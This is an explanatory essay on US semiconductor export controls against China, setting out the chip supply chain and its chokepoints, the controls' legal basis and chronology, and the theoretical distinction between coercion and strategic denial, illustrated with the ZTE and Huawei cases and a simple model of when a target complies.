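# Coercion and strategic denial as goals of semiconductor export controls

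## What chip export controls restrict and why they give leverage

An export control forbids selling a listed item to a listed destination or user, or for a listed use, without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States has tightened such rules to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, or chips, and to the software and machinery used to make them. The rules have force because a few firms, almost all in the United States or friendly countries, control the most difficult stages of chipmaking, so a buyer they turn away has no other supplier in the short run.

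There is less agreement about what the controls are for. Suppose the US Commerce Department refuses an American company a licence to ship AI chips to a buyer in Shanghai. The goal may be coercion, in which case Washington would allow the sale if Beijing changed some policy that Washington dislikes. Or it may be strategic denial, which means keeping China's computing capacity lower than it would otherwise be, whatever Beijing offers. The applicant would get the same letter in both cases, but a government that wants to bargain must be able to restore supply, while one that wants to keep a rival weak must be able to withhold it for years. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank's review of 20 cases of American economic pressure, treats technology denial and trade coercion in separate chapters. In practice, the goal is often unclear, because US policymakers rarely set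 out clear objectives when they use economic weapons, as Fishman observes in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026).

### How an advanced AI chip comes to exist

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and contains billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Oxman (2026) divided chips broadly into logic chips, which perform calculations, and memory chips. Most of the argument over China concerns the graphics processing unit (GPU), a logic chip that carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company that designs GPUs, has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, according to Fishman. It does not manufacture its chips, and it relies on a few specialised suppliers at each step from the design to the finished product.

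Chip production starts with design. Nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate what a chip should do into a pattern that a factory can produce. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85 percent. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to the German group Siemens.

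The factory, or fab, then needs machines to build the pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Some deposit thin films of material, others etch parts of them away, and lithography machines use light to print the pattern that the etching follows. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?* says the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on this technology, and the Dutch government does not let ASML sell its EUV machines to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says this should in principle rule out Chinese production at the two- and three-nanometre "nodes", the industry's names for its newest manufacturing generations. However, a fab can get part of the way with the previous generation of machines by printing one layer in several passes.

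Other kinds of equipment come largely from American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. China was a large and growing customer before the controls tightened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), McGuire, who helped make these policies at the White House and the State Department, ranked controls on equipment and advanced chips among Washington's most powerful tools in its technological competition with China.

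Fabrication is even more concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading chips, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calls its importance as a chokepoint at the wafer stage "unmatched". Ordinary memory cannot deliver data to a GPU fast enough, so manufacturers package the GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with very fast connections to the GPU. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM. Washington added HBM to its countrywide restrictions on China in December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* attributes this step to HBM's critical role in AI.

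China still depends on foreign suppliers for much of what the most advanced chip production requires. An earlier brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. That description is now too strong, since the Chinese company Huawei has its own line of AI chips, Ascend.

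Analysts call a stage of the supply chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that a buyer who is cut off has no quick substitute. A large market share is not enough. In Fishman's example, the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020. When Beijing curbed exports, American shelves emptied, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman therefore counts something as a chokepoint only if one country or a close coalition dominates the market, substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and a cutoff hurts the target much more than the country imposing it.

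The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) disputes the chokepoint idea as a basis for policy. It traces the idea's use in chip policy to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published in 2020, and objects that writers on the subject have never defined the term clearly. It adds that industry managers doubt that any technological lead lasts long, because engineering problems usually have more than one solution. This is a better argument that chokepoints are temporary than that they don't exist. A fab that cannot buy an EUV machine this year is still constrained, even if a Chinese supplier eventually provides an alternative.

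### Why computing power matters

Developers train an AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go. Training the largest models takes many thousands of GPUs, and serving them to users takes more. A developer short of chips can still do good research, but must train smaller models, wait longer, or rent computing time in someone else's data centre.

Governments also care about military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, has said that China uses advanced chips and the computing they enable to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and logistics, and improve autonomous military systems. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* quotes the statement, which also mentions human rights abuses. Advanced chips are "dual-use" goods, with civilian and military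 applications. The same processor can train a chatbot or help simulate a warhead, and a licensing officer cannot tell from the hardware how it will be used. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which it seeks to apply commercial advances to military ends. A control that keeps chips from the Chinese army is therefore likely to keep them from many ordinary Chinese companies too.

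### How a US control works in law

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control dual-use exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the system and chairs an interagency process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today, notes that the authority has no expiry date. Controls therefore do not lapse unless they include an end date.

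The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of items that may need a licence, depending on their destination. Chips are listed based on their technical performance, so designers can avoid the controls by staying under the limits. After the first limits appeared, Nvidia made chips for China that fell just below them, and in October 2023 BIS changed the performance measure to cover those chips. BIS can also notify a company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence. It did this to suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software in May 2025, then withdrew the requirement that July.

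Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the review policy, the rule officials use to decide applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows strong reason otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips but had a better chance of getting one. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards against remote use by others.

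A long review can have some of the same effects as a refusal. In a survey of semiconductor and information technology companies that CSIS published in March 2026, 56 percent reported review times averaging more than 180 days, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days.

Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled items only under licence. BIS may add an organisation it believes is involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Hull (2023) testified to a congressional commission on China that the government had once used the list mostly against front companies and had since broadened it. By CSIS's count, BIS added about 10 Chinese companies a year between 2014 and 2018 and 264 in 2024, although many of the later additions were for helping Russia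 to evade controls. A listing covers only the organisations it names, so a listed company can sometimes keep buying controlled items through a subsidiary. The affiliates rule of September 2025, since suspended, extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones.

These controls would do little if foreign suppliers could replace American ones. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. For example, between September 2020 and September 2024, Robert Bosch, an engineering group based in Stuttgart, exported about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei, which was on the Entity List, and to its affiliates. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the rule applied because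 the equipment used to make the goods was itself the direct product of US software or technology. BIS (2026) announced in June that Bosch would pay a $36 million penalty.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the best-known general account of this kind of power. They argue that economic networks tend to grow unevenly because newcomers find it cheaper and more useful to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state can use a hub to monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the firms there. In their case studies, the United States and its allies could exclude countries from SWIFT,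 the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet.

For chips, the 2018 act and the foreign direct product rule provide that machinery. Farrell and Newman's later essay, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, cites Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export control system from 2010 to 2017. In Wolf's view, foreign dependence on American equipment puts every cutting-edge AI chip "on the planet" under US controls.

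The theory explains why a state at the centre of a network can cut others off, but not what purpose the cutoff serves. Farrell and Newman mention compelling policy change and deterring unwanted actions among the uses of a hub, but they define the chokepoint effect as keeping adversaries out of the network. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accordingly treats the theory as explaining power both to coerce and to deny capabilities. A state needs the same position in the network, and much the same law, whether it closes a hub to win a concession or to keep a rival short of chips.

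China also holds some of the hubs. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the powerful magnets in many motors, vehicles and weapons. It also dominates the production of gallium, which is used in some specialised chips. Beijing began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and for several rare earths in April 2025. Rare earths clearly show the asymmetry in Fishman's test. China earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the supply of one of them, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. That estimate seems very high for a single metal, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed China's loss. New supply would also be slow to arrive, because a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach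 production.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule to goods made abroad for the company in May and August 2020 (BIS, *Robert Bosch GmbH Order*, 2026). In October 2022 it restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them for China as a whole, not just for individual firms. From 2025 Washington and Beijing negotiated over export controls alongside tariffs and rare earths, and each suspended some of its measures. A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese users from getting around the existing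 restrictions by remote access.

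## Coercion and denial defined and told apart

A state practises coercion when it threatens or imposes a cost to change what another state chooses to do. It practises strategic denial when it withholds an input to limit what a rival is able to do. For export controls, the practical difference is that a target of coercion can end the cutoff by doing something the sender (the state imposing the restriction) wants, while no concession would end a cutoff meant for denial.

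The distinction comes from the study of war. Schelling contrasted coercion with "brute force" in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An army that uses brute force takes what it wants by overcoming the enemy's strength, and can do so without knowing what the enemy values. A coercer needs that knowledge because it wants the enemy to weigh the threatened pain against what it would lose by giving in. The enemy must also understand which behaviour will bring the pain and which will avert it, so the threat needs an assurance, stated or implied, that the enemy will be spared if it complies. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed. If the coercer valued the enemy's pain above anything the enemy could concede, it would have no reason to bargain.

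Schelling's example of a jail shows that the same instrument can succeed in opposite ways. A jail meant to confine criminals succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to deter crime succeeds when few people have to be sent there. Similarly, a coercive cutoff of chip sales has worked when the target concedes and sales resume. Denial has worked if, years later, the rival still has fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have had, and resuming sales would mean the sender had given up.

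Denial can achieve only goals that don't require the target's cooperation. Withholding GPUs may slow a Chinese weapons programme, but it cannot by itself free a prisoner or restart exports of rare earths, because the Chinese government would have to decide to do either. In principle, coercion can obtain anything the target is able to give, but it fails if the target would rather endure the harm than comply.

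Coercion and denial can also occur together at different levels. Schelling observed that German bombs in 1940 might frighten individual Londoners into fleeing, while for Churchill's government they were a source of inefficiency and no reason to change policy. An Entity List entry can likewise coerce a company while denying capability to its government. A listed Chinese company may replace its managers or drop a military customer to get off the list, while the Chinese government concedes nothing but has a weaker supplier for as long as the listing lasts.

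### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion covers both deterrence, which aims to stop the target from doing something it has not yet done, and compellence, which aims to make it start, stop or reverse something. Schelling coined "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* because English had no settled word for the more active kind of threat. A state that deters draws a line and waits for the target to move first, whereas a state that compels usually has to act first and keep up the punishment until the target responds. The compelling state must therefore be able to tolerate the punishment's effects on itself for that long. It also has to set a deadline and say how much it wants, because a demand to "go back", in Schelling's example, raises the question of how far, while "Stop where you are" is simple.

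One of his cases is a supply cutoff in June 1945. French troops under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Truman had told the French what he wanted them to do and that doing it would restore their supplies, and he succeeded without firing on an ally.

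With a deterrent chip control, the supplier would keep selling but announce that sales would stop if the buyer did some specified thing, such as attacking a neighbour. This fits Schelling's remark that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, since a supplier that has already stopped selling has less left to threaten.

### Classifications of economic pressure

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) sorted economic pressure by its purpose, because governments use the same weapons for different ends. In his terms, economic sanctions lower a country's overall welfare to make its government change its political behaviour. A state fights a trade war to get better terms of trade. Economic warfare weakens an adversary's economic potential to weaken its military. For Pape, a US threat to punish China economically is an economic sanction if it concerns human rights and part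 of a trade war if it concerns copyright infringement. Both are coercion, since Beijing could end the pressure by changing a policy. Pape measures the pressure of economic sanctions by lost national output, of a trade war by the change in the price of the affected goods, and of economic warfare by the change in military production.

Economic warfare is close to strategic denial but broader, because it attacks the whole economy. In a footnote, Pape describes a narrower version, the strategic embargo, which withholds specific critical commodities to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities. Strategic denial of chips is a strategic embargo in this sense. The footnote cites *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's 1992 history of how the United States and its allies controlled high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. Mastanduno's strategies for trade with an adversary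 include economic warfare, strategic embargo and linkage, which makes trade depend on the adversary's political conduct. Linkage is coercion when the sender threatens to withdraw trade, and inducement when it offers more.

Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, classifies the best-known historical case, the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, as economic warfare. The Western allies coordinated these export controls through a committee called CoCom. Førland considers it misleading to call the embargo an example of economic sanctions, as writers often did, because he argues that Western governments wanted to weaken Soviet military capabilities and never intended to make Soviet leaders change their conduct. He uses "economic warfare" for a range of policies that weaken the economic base of an adversary's power, and treats the strategic embargo as one means to that end.

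Førland also reports a definition of "strategic goods" that fits chips well. A good is strategic if the adversary is relatively inefficient at producing it and if it contributes, directly or indirectly, to military potential. By importing such goods, a country frees resources for things it makes more efficiently. Because the definition concerns relative cost, an advanced chip remains strategic even after a Chinese fab produces one, until making it at home costs China little more than importing it. The definition's weakness is that almost anything contributes indirectly to military potential. Førland notes that in both world wars, attempts to embargo only strategic goods ended in embargoes on nearly everything.

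Research on sanctions makes much the same division under different labels. Giumelli's *New Analytical Categories for Assessing EU Sanctions* (2010) starts from the common assumption that sanctions exist to change a target's behaviour, and adds that governments also impose them to constrain a target or to send a signal. *Signal, constrain, and coerce*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, defines all three goals. Coercive sanctions impose costs to build leverage for negotiations. Constraining sanctions seek to prevent the target from pursuing its course of action, through means that include bans on dual-use technology. Signalling sanctions express determination and warn of further action. ECFR places deterrence under signalling, whereas Schelling places it under coercion. Schelling's placement is more useful for export controls because a deterrent threat has a condition attached,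 which a signal need not have.

The most recent American wording is in Emily Kilcrease's 2026 review for CNAS, which uses "economic pressure" as the general term for both attempts to alter another nation's behaviour and attempts to constrain its capabilities "without an expectation of behavior change". Its chapter on technology denial says that such efforts are generally not meant to be coercive and seek to limit an adversary's options well before a crisis. However, the review scores all its cases on the same 11 criteria of effective pressure, including "reversibility", which means that the sender linked the pressure to changes in the target's behaviour. This criterion is sensible for a sanction on Libya but makes little sense for a denial policy, because a sender that offers to restore supply in return for better behaviour is no longer practising denial.

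These labels affect how analysts judge success. The political scientist David Baldwin wanted "economic sanctions" to cover every use of economic statecraft, including economic warfare and rallying voters at home, and he wanted to count a measure as a success if it achieved any of these goals. Pape objected that different goals have different causes of success, and that a policy with enough possible goals can never fail. The leading database of the time listed 40 successes for economic sanctions, and Pape removed six of them because they did not meet his definition of economic sanctions.

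### Other meanings of "denial"

Officials deny a licence when they refuse an application. BIS can also place a company under a denial order, which cuts it off from US goods. A government can use either legal act to coerce or to keep a rival weak, so a presumption of denial in the licensing rules does not prove that strategic denial is the goal.

In military strategy, deterrence by denial means persuading an adversary that an attack would fail, as when an island buys enough anti-ship missiles to make an invasion look hopeless. Pape, in his earlier work on air power, wrote of coercion by denial, in which the coercer defeats the target's military plan so that the target concedes. For example, a bombing campaign might cut an army's supply lines until its government accepts terms. Both strategies depend on the adversary deciding to call off the attack or accept the terms, so both belong to coercion.

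Strategic denial does not depend on such a decision, although it may lead to one. CNAS says that technology denial deters or constrains conflict by degrading an adversary's military capabilities. A government whose army lacks modern weapons may decide against a war. Pape similarly argues that economic warfare coerces, if at all, by persuading the target that its reduced strength has put some objectives out of reach. But denial benefits the sender if it leaves the rival's army weaker than it would otherwise have been, even if the rival's leaders never change their plans.

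### Motives that are neither coercion nor denial

A government may restrict trade mainly to be seen doing so. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, Western sanctions on South Africa between 1985 and 1991 were meant mainly to satisfy domestic constituencies, make a moral statement and warn future offenders. Kustra, in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints* (2023), reads the 1985 sanctions as coercion, meant to hurt the white ruling class until it preferred to end apartheid. He counts the earlier arms embargo as a constraint. Well-informed observers can disagree about the purpose of the same measures decades later, partly because the governments had several purposes at once.

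Protecting domestic firms is another possible motive. Kustra cites Kaempfer and Lowenberg, who argued in 1988 that sanctions benefit industries that compete with imports from the target. This explains import restrictions better than export controls, which take customers away from domestic sellers. An export control can still help firms further down the supply chain, for example if a lack of GPUs weakens the Chinese competitors of American AI developers. The policy then has a commercial purpose, though its immediate effect on the rival is the same as that of strategic denial.

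Lee and Maher (2022), in *US economic statecraft and great power competition*, separate commercial rivalry from containment by comparing China with Japan. In the 1980s Japan was both an American ally and a formidable competitor in semiconductors. Washington responded to the competition with export restraints that Japan agreed to, deals to devalue the dollar, and bilateral semiconductor agreements, but it did not place Japan under anything like CoCom or today's Entity List. Lee and Maher attribute the difference to how US officials perceived each rival's economic capability and the kind of security challenge it posed. The comparison suggests that commercial rivalry alone did not lead Washington to withhold technology, although one case cannot prove this.

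Revenue is easier to separate from coercion and denial. An export control that stops a sale raises no money, unlike a tariff. A government can charge for licences or take a share of the proceeds, but then it earns more by approving more sales. A government that depends on this revenue has a reason not to pursue strategic denial or threaten a cutoff.

### Five tests

An observer who has no access to a government's private deliberations can still ask five things about a control.

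| Test | Points to coercion | Points to denial |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sender state a demand? | Yes, and the target could meet it | No, or only a description of the threat the target poses |
| Did it state a condition for relief? | Yes, tied to the target's conduct | No |
| Did it warn the target before the cutoff? | Yes, with time to comply | No |
| What does the control aim at? | Pain felt by decision-makers | An input to a particular capability |
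| What does the sender later adjust it to? | The target's conduct | The target's technical progress and its ways round the control |

The condition for relief is the most informative of these because it distinguishes coercion from denial by definition. A demand without such a condition can mislead, since governments often announce a grievance when they impose a control, and the target cannot learn from a grievance about the past what it could do now to obtain relief.

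Imposing controls without warning is weaker evidence of denial. Schelling notes that a compellent threat often has to be set in motion before anyone believes it, so a coercer may also restrict exports first and negotiate afterwards.

One way to apply the fourth test is to look at how the sender chose the goods. The United States once banned exports of jewellery, gold watches and fur coats to North Korea. These goods have no military use, and a former State Department official explained the ban as a way to take away one of Kim Jong Il's tools of control. By contrast, a rule that lists chips by their processing speed is aimed at limiting what a buyer can compute. It will also hurt companies and perhaps the officials who depend on their success, but the drafters could have caused more pain by restricting goods with larger sales and less military value.

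The fifth test needs several years of evidence, but it is useful because it relies on what the sender did after the announcement, when a government has had time to reveal its priorities.

### Why a sender might give no warning

Kustra's model explains why the third test works. A target divides its income between consumption goods and resources for a policy that the sender dislikes. The more resources it buys, the higher the level of the policy. The resource might be fissile material for a nuclear weapons programme or GPUs for a military AI programme. In each round, the sender decides whether to impose sanctions now and whether to threaten them for the next round if the policy exceeds some threshold. The target then chooses the level of its policy, and the game repeats without end.

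Kustra first considers sanctions that hurt the sender as well, so that it would rather not impose them. He calls these deterrence sanctions, although the logic also covers compellence. Let *C* be what the target gets from a round in which it complies, *D* what it gets from a round in which it defies the sender without punishment, and *P* what it gets from a round under sanctions. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round. The target complies if

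*δ* × (*C* − *P*) ≥ *D* − *C*

The left-hand side is the loss from punishment, discounted because it lies in the future, and the right-hand side is the one-off gain from defiance. The sender must also be willing to carry out the threat. If both sides know all of these values, the sender demands as much as the target will bear, the target complies, and nobody imposes sanctions. On this account, sanctions result from miscalculation and should not last long.

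The result changes if the sanctions reduce the disliked policy so much that the sender is better off with them, despite its own lost trade. Kustra calls these constraining sanctions. The sender no longer has to prove that it would carry out its threat. It might still hold off if the target agreed to restrain itself by enough to be worth more to the sender than the sanctions. But the target may be unable to promise this credibly, because it gains too much from defiance, fears the punishment too little, or gives too little weight to the future. In that case, the sender does best to impose the sanctions at once and keep them in every round, because a warning would only allow the target one more round of the policy at its full level.

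Kustra's example is al-Qaeda. Its members had vowed to die fighting the United States, and no economic penalty could deter them. Washington imposed sanctions with a few hours' notice. Kustra applies the same reasoning to controls on military technology. If no later punishment would reliably stop an enemy from using a weapon, a country should not sell the enemy that weapon, whatever assurances the enemy gives.

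For chips, a warning hurts the sender more than the model implies, because buyers can stockpile both chips and the machines that make them. A buyer with three months' notice can place three months of extra orders. Analysts cited by CNAS believe that stockpiled equipment helped the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produce the seven-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone released in 2023.

In a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases, 34 percent had no threat stage. Kustra's model can explain these cases, which the older theory of sanctions as threats cannot. But he does not show that the senders in those cases wanted to constrain anyone. He acknowledges other explanations that his model leaves out, such as a president's wish to gain approval at home, and those could also lead a government to act without warning. The lack of a threat is therefore what one would expect from a policy of denial, but it does not prove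 that denial was the goal.

In the model, only sanctions that raise the price of the resource itself are certain to reduce the policy, setting aside the very rare goods that people buy more of as the price rises. A ban on other goods may backfire. For example, a dictator who cannot buy luxuries to reward his supporters may spend the money on secret police instead. A sender that wants to constrain a rival therefore has good reason to target the resource, as the fourth test assumes.

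The model also implies that the line between choices and abilities is not sharp. A constrained target still chooses how much to spend on its policy, and it spends less because the resource costs more. Unlike a coerced target, it cannot bring the price back down by changing its behaviour. Because the model repeats the same round indefinitely, it leaves out indigenisation, the replacement of foreign inputs with domestic ones. A real target may learn to make the resource itself, which would weaken the constraint over time.

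### ZTE and Huawei

The cases of two Chinese telecommunications companies show how the tests work. The Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 and Huawei in 2019, both for violating US sanctions on Iran. CNAS describes what followed.

ZTE settled in March 2017, agreeing to pay $1.2 billion and overhaul its management. Commerce suspended a denial order on condition that the company kept to the terms. In 2018 Commerce found that ZTE had broken the settlement several times and activated the order, which cut the company off from all US goods. ZTE relied so heavily on American technology that this could have put it out of business. Shortly afterwards President Trump spoke by telephone with Xi Jinping, and Commerce reached a new settlement with ZTE and lifted the order. Trump was reportedly trying to ease tensions while he pursued a trade deal with China.

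Four of the tests clearly point to coercion. ZTE knew what Washington demanded, the settlement set the condition for relief, the suspended order served as a warning, and Commerce restored supply after a new agreement. The remaining test also points to coercion, though less directly, because the order covered all US goods and was not aimed at any particular capability. It is less clear whom Washington was coercing. Legally, the target was a company, and Washington demanded that it obey the law. But the call between the two presidents and the trade talks suggest that relief for ZTE had also become something to trade with Beijing. If so, Washington was practising linkage, hoping for a concession that had little to do with Iran.

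Huawei's case began with the same accusation but took a different course. American suppliers soon found that they could legally supply the company from their overseas plants. In 2020 Commerce closed that route with the foreign direct product rule. The restrictions put an estimated $10 billion or more in American sales at risk. After pressure from industry, Commerce licensed less sensitive sales but kept tight control over goods that could help Huawei build 5G networks.

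The stated grievance about Iran would fit coercion, but Huawei got no settlement like ZTE's, and the restrictions grew. The 2020 change responded to a gap in supply, not to anything Huawei had done about Iran, and the licensing compromise separated goods by the capability they supported. These facts point to denial. But the compromise came about because American companies were losing money, which none of the five tests covers.

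CNAS gives three interpretations of Huawei's listing, and Washington never settled on one. The listing may have been a justified response to sanctions violations, an attempt to limit Huawei's growth in advanced networks while preserving American revenue, or an attempt to destroy the company. Washington also restricted purchases of Chinese equipment to keep it out of American networks, for fear of espionage. That aim is defensive, and it does not require Huawei to make concessions or become weaker.

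The uncertainty made it harder for Washington to win over allies, and it leaves analysts unsure how to judge the result. Huawei lost sales in many advanced economies and its progress slowed, so the policy had some success if the aim was denial but failed if the aim was to kill the company.

### Where the tests fail

The tests rely heavily on public statements, but a government may have good reason to make its demands in private, because a target often finds it easier to give way if nobody knows it was threatened. Officials may also dislike the word "coercion". *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that the word makes military professionals uneasy because it suggests blackmail, even though they fully understand deterrence. The absence of a public demand, or even an official's statement that a policy is not coercive, should therefore count for less than a record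 of how the sender responded when the target offered something.

A second difficulty is that "the sender" is rarely a single person with a single aim. In Cold War Washington, according to CNAS, the Pentagon pushed for expansive controls while the Commerce Department argued for restraint. President Reagan's 1981 controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline had two aims. He presented them as a response to martial law in Poland, which implies a demand. An equally important objective was to stop the pipeline from deepening Europe's reliance on Soviet energy, and a change of policy in Warsaw would have made no difference to that aim. If officials have different goals, the tests can correctly identify each faction's goal without showing which one the government would follow in a negotiation.

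Goals can also change while the restriction stays in place. The American embargo on Cuba began in 1960 as a dispute over confiscated property. It became an effort to keep the Soviet Union out of the Western Hemisphere, and later a punishment for Castro's hold on power. Congress wrote it into law in the 1990s, which limited the relief any president could offer. CNAS attributes later changes in the embargo more to American domestic politics than to Cuban conduct, so the fifth test would not be useful here. Kustra adds that Washington demanded an end to Cuba's support for foreign rebels, and that the sanctions reduced Cuba's ability to provide that support but did not end it. A policy can fail to coerce its target and still constrain it, so its effects are poor evidence of what policymakers wanted.

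The Cold War embargo is the hardest case for the fifth test. Washington eased its controls on the Soviet Union during the détente of the 1970s and tightened them after the invasion of Afghanistan. The timing fits two explanations. Western governments may have been adjusting the controls to reward Soviet concessions, which would count against Førland's classification. Or they may have been revising their estimate of the threat, which would be consistent with it, since a government that denies weapons technology to an enemy will naturally relax its controls when the enemy seems less dangerous, even if it promised nothing in return for better behaviour. Only a record of what Western governments offered Moscow could show which explanation is right.

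Finally, governments have an incentive to redefine their goals once the results are known. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, judges that sanctions have a poor record of coercing targets and a better record of constraining them, but that success at constraining is harder to see. Its example is Russia, which is still fighting in Ukraine but arguably less effectively than it would without sanctions. This may well be true, but it is also a convenient argument for officials whose demands the target has ignored. Statements made when a control took effect are therefore better evidence of its purpose than later explanations.

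## Why coercion depends on a believable promise to lift the controls

A government that wants to bargain with export controls has to convince the target that they will harm it if it refuses but not if it complies. Governments easily neglect the second part because the harm makes the controls look powerful.

The argument starts from the premise that a target concedes only if it expects conceding to leave it better off. If the controls will stay in place regardless, they give the target no reason to concede, however much harm they do. The harm must therefore depend on what the target does, and the target must believe this. Even if the target fully believes the threat to impose controls, coercion can fail if it doesn't believe the promise to lift them.

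### The compliance condition

Let *L* be the target's loss from the controls and *c* the cost to it of the concession. Let *p* be the chance that it suffers the loss after refusing, and *r* the chance that it suffers the loss after complying. A target that refuses expects to lose *pL*. A target that complies gives up *c* and still expects to lose *rL*. Complying is the better choice only if

*c* < (*p* − *r*)*L*

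The right-hand side is a ceiling on what the sender can obtain. Suppose *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.9. If the target thinks there is a 0.1 chance of suffering the controls after it complies, it will give up anything it values at less than 80. If it puts that chance at 0.7, the ceiling falls to 20, even though the controls are just as painful and the threat is just as believable.

Pure denial is the case where *r* equals *p*. The ceiling is then zero, so the sender cannot obtain even a trivial concession. The value of *r* can also exceed *p*, for example if complying means admitting to something that would bring new penalties. The target would then do better to refuse even if the concession itself did it no harm.

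In the example with a ceiling of 20, making the threat certain would raise the ceiling only to 30. Reducing *r* to 0.1 would raise it to 80. To get the same result through severity alone, the sender would have to make the controls four times as painful.

The formula simplifies the decision to a single choice by a target that is indifferent to risk, and it treats the controls as equally harmful after compliance and after refusal. The cost *c* can also be larger than it looks, because a concession may weaken the target in later disputes or encourage others to make demands. Still, the formula shows why compellence is harder than deterrence. A supplier that only wants to deter need only keep selling, whereas one that has already cut off supply must act to lower *r*.

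Scholars often assumed that *r* was close to zero, because punishing a target hurts the sender too, and a sender that had got what it wanted would have no reason to continue. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, disputes this in a study of attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. He cites estimates that American threats of all kinds have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, which is a poor record for a country with so much power to hurt others.

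### How power affects threats and assurances

One explanation is that power makes assurances harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a stronger state can carry out its threats more easily, which raises *p*, but can also make further demands after the target has complied, which raises *r*. Greater power could therefore make compliance more or less likely. A strong state can compensate with what they call a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of keeping its agreements and not pressing targets that have already given in. In their theory, such a reputation lowers *r* without making the state's threats less believable.

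A survey experiment in March 2018 tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as policy advisers in a fictional crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, and threatened to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refused.

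The researchers randomly varied whether respondents were told that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. All respondents read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020, but the researchers also randomly varied whether China had since kept to the settlement or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused, how likely it was to do so even if Washington agreed, and how firmly the United States should resist.

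Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.2. A reputation for restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.3 points and had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat. Such a reputation also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

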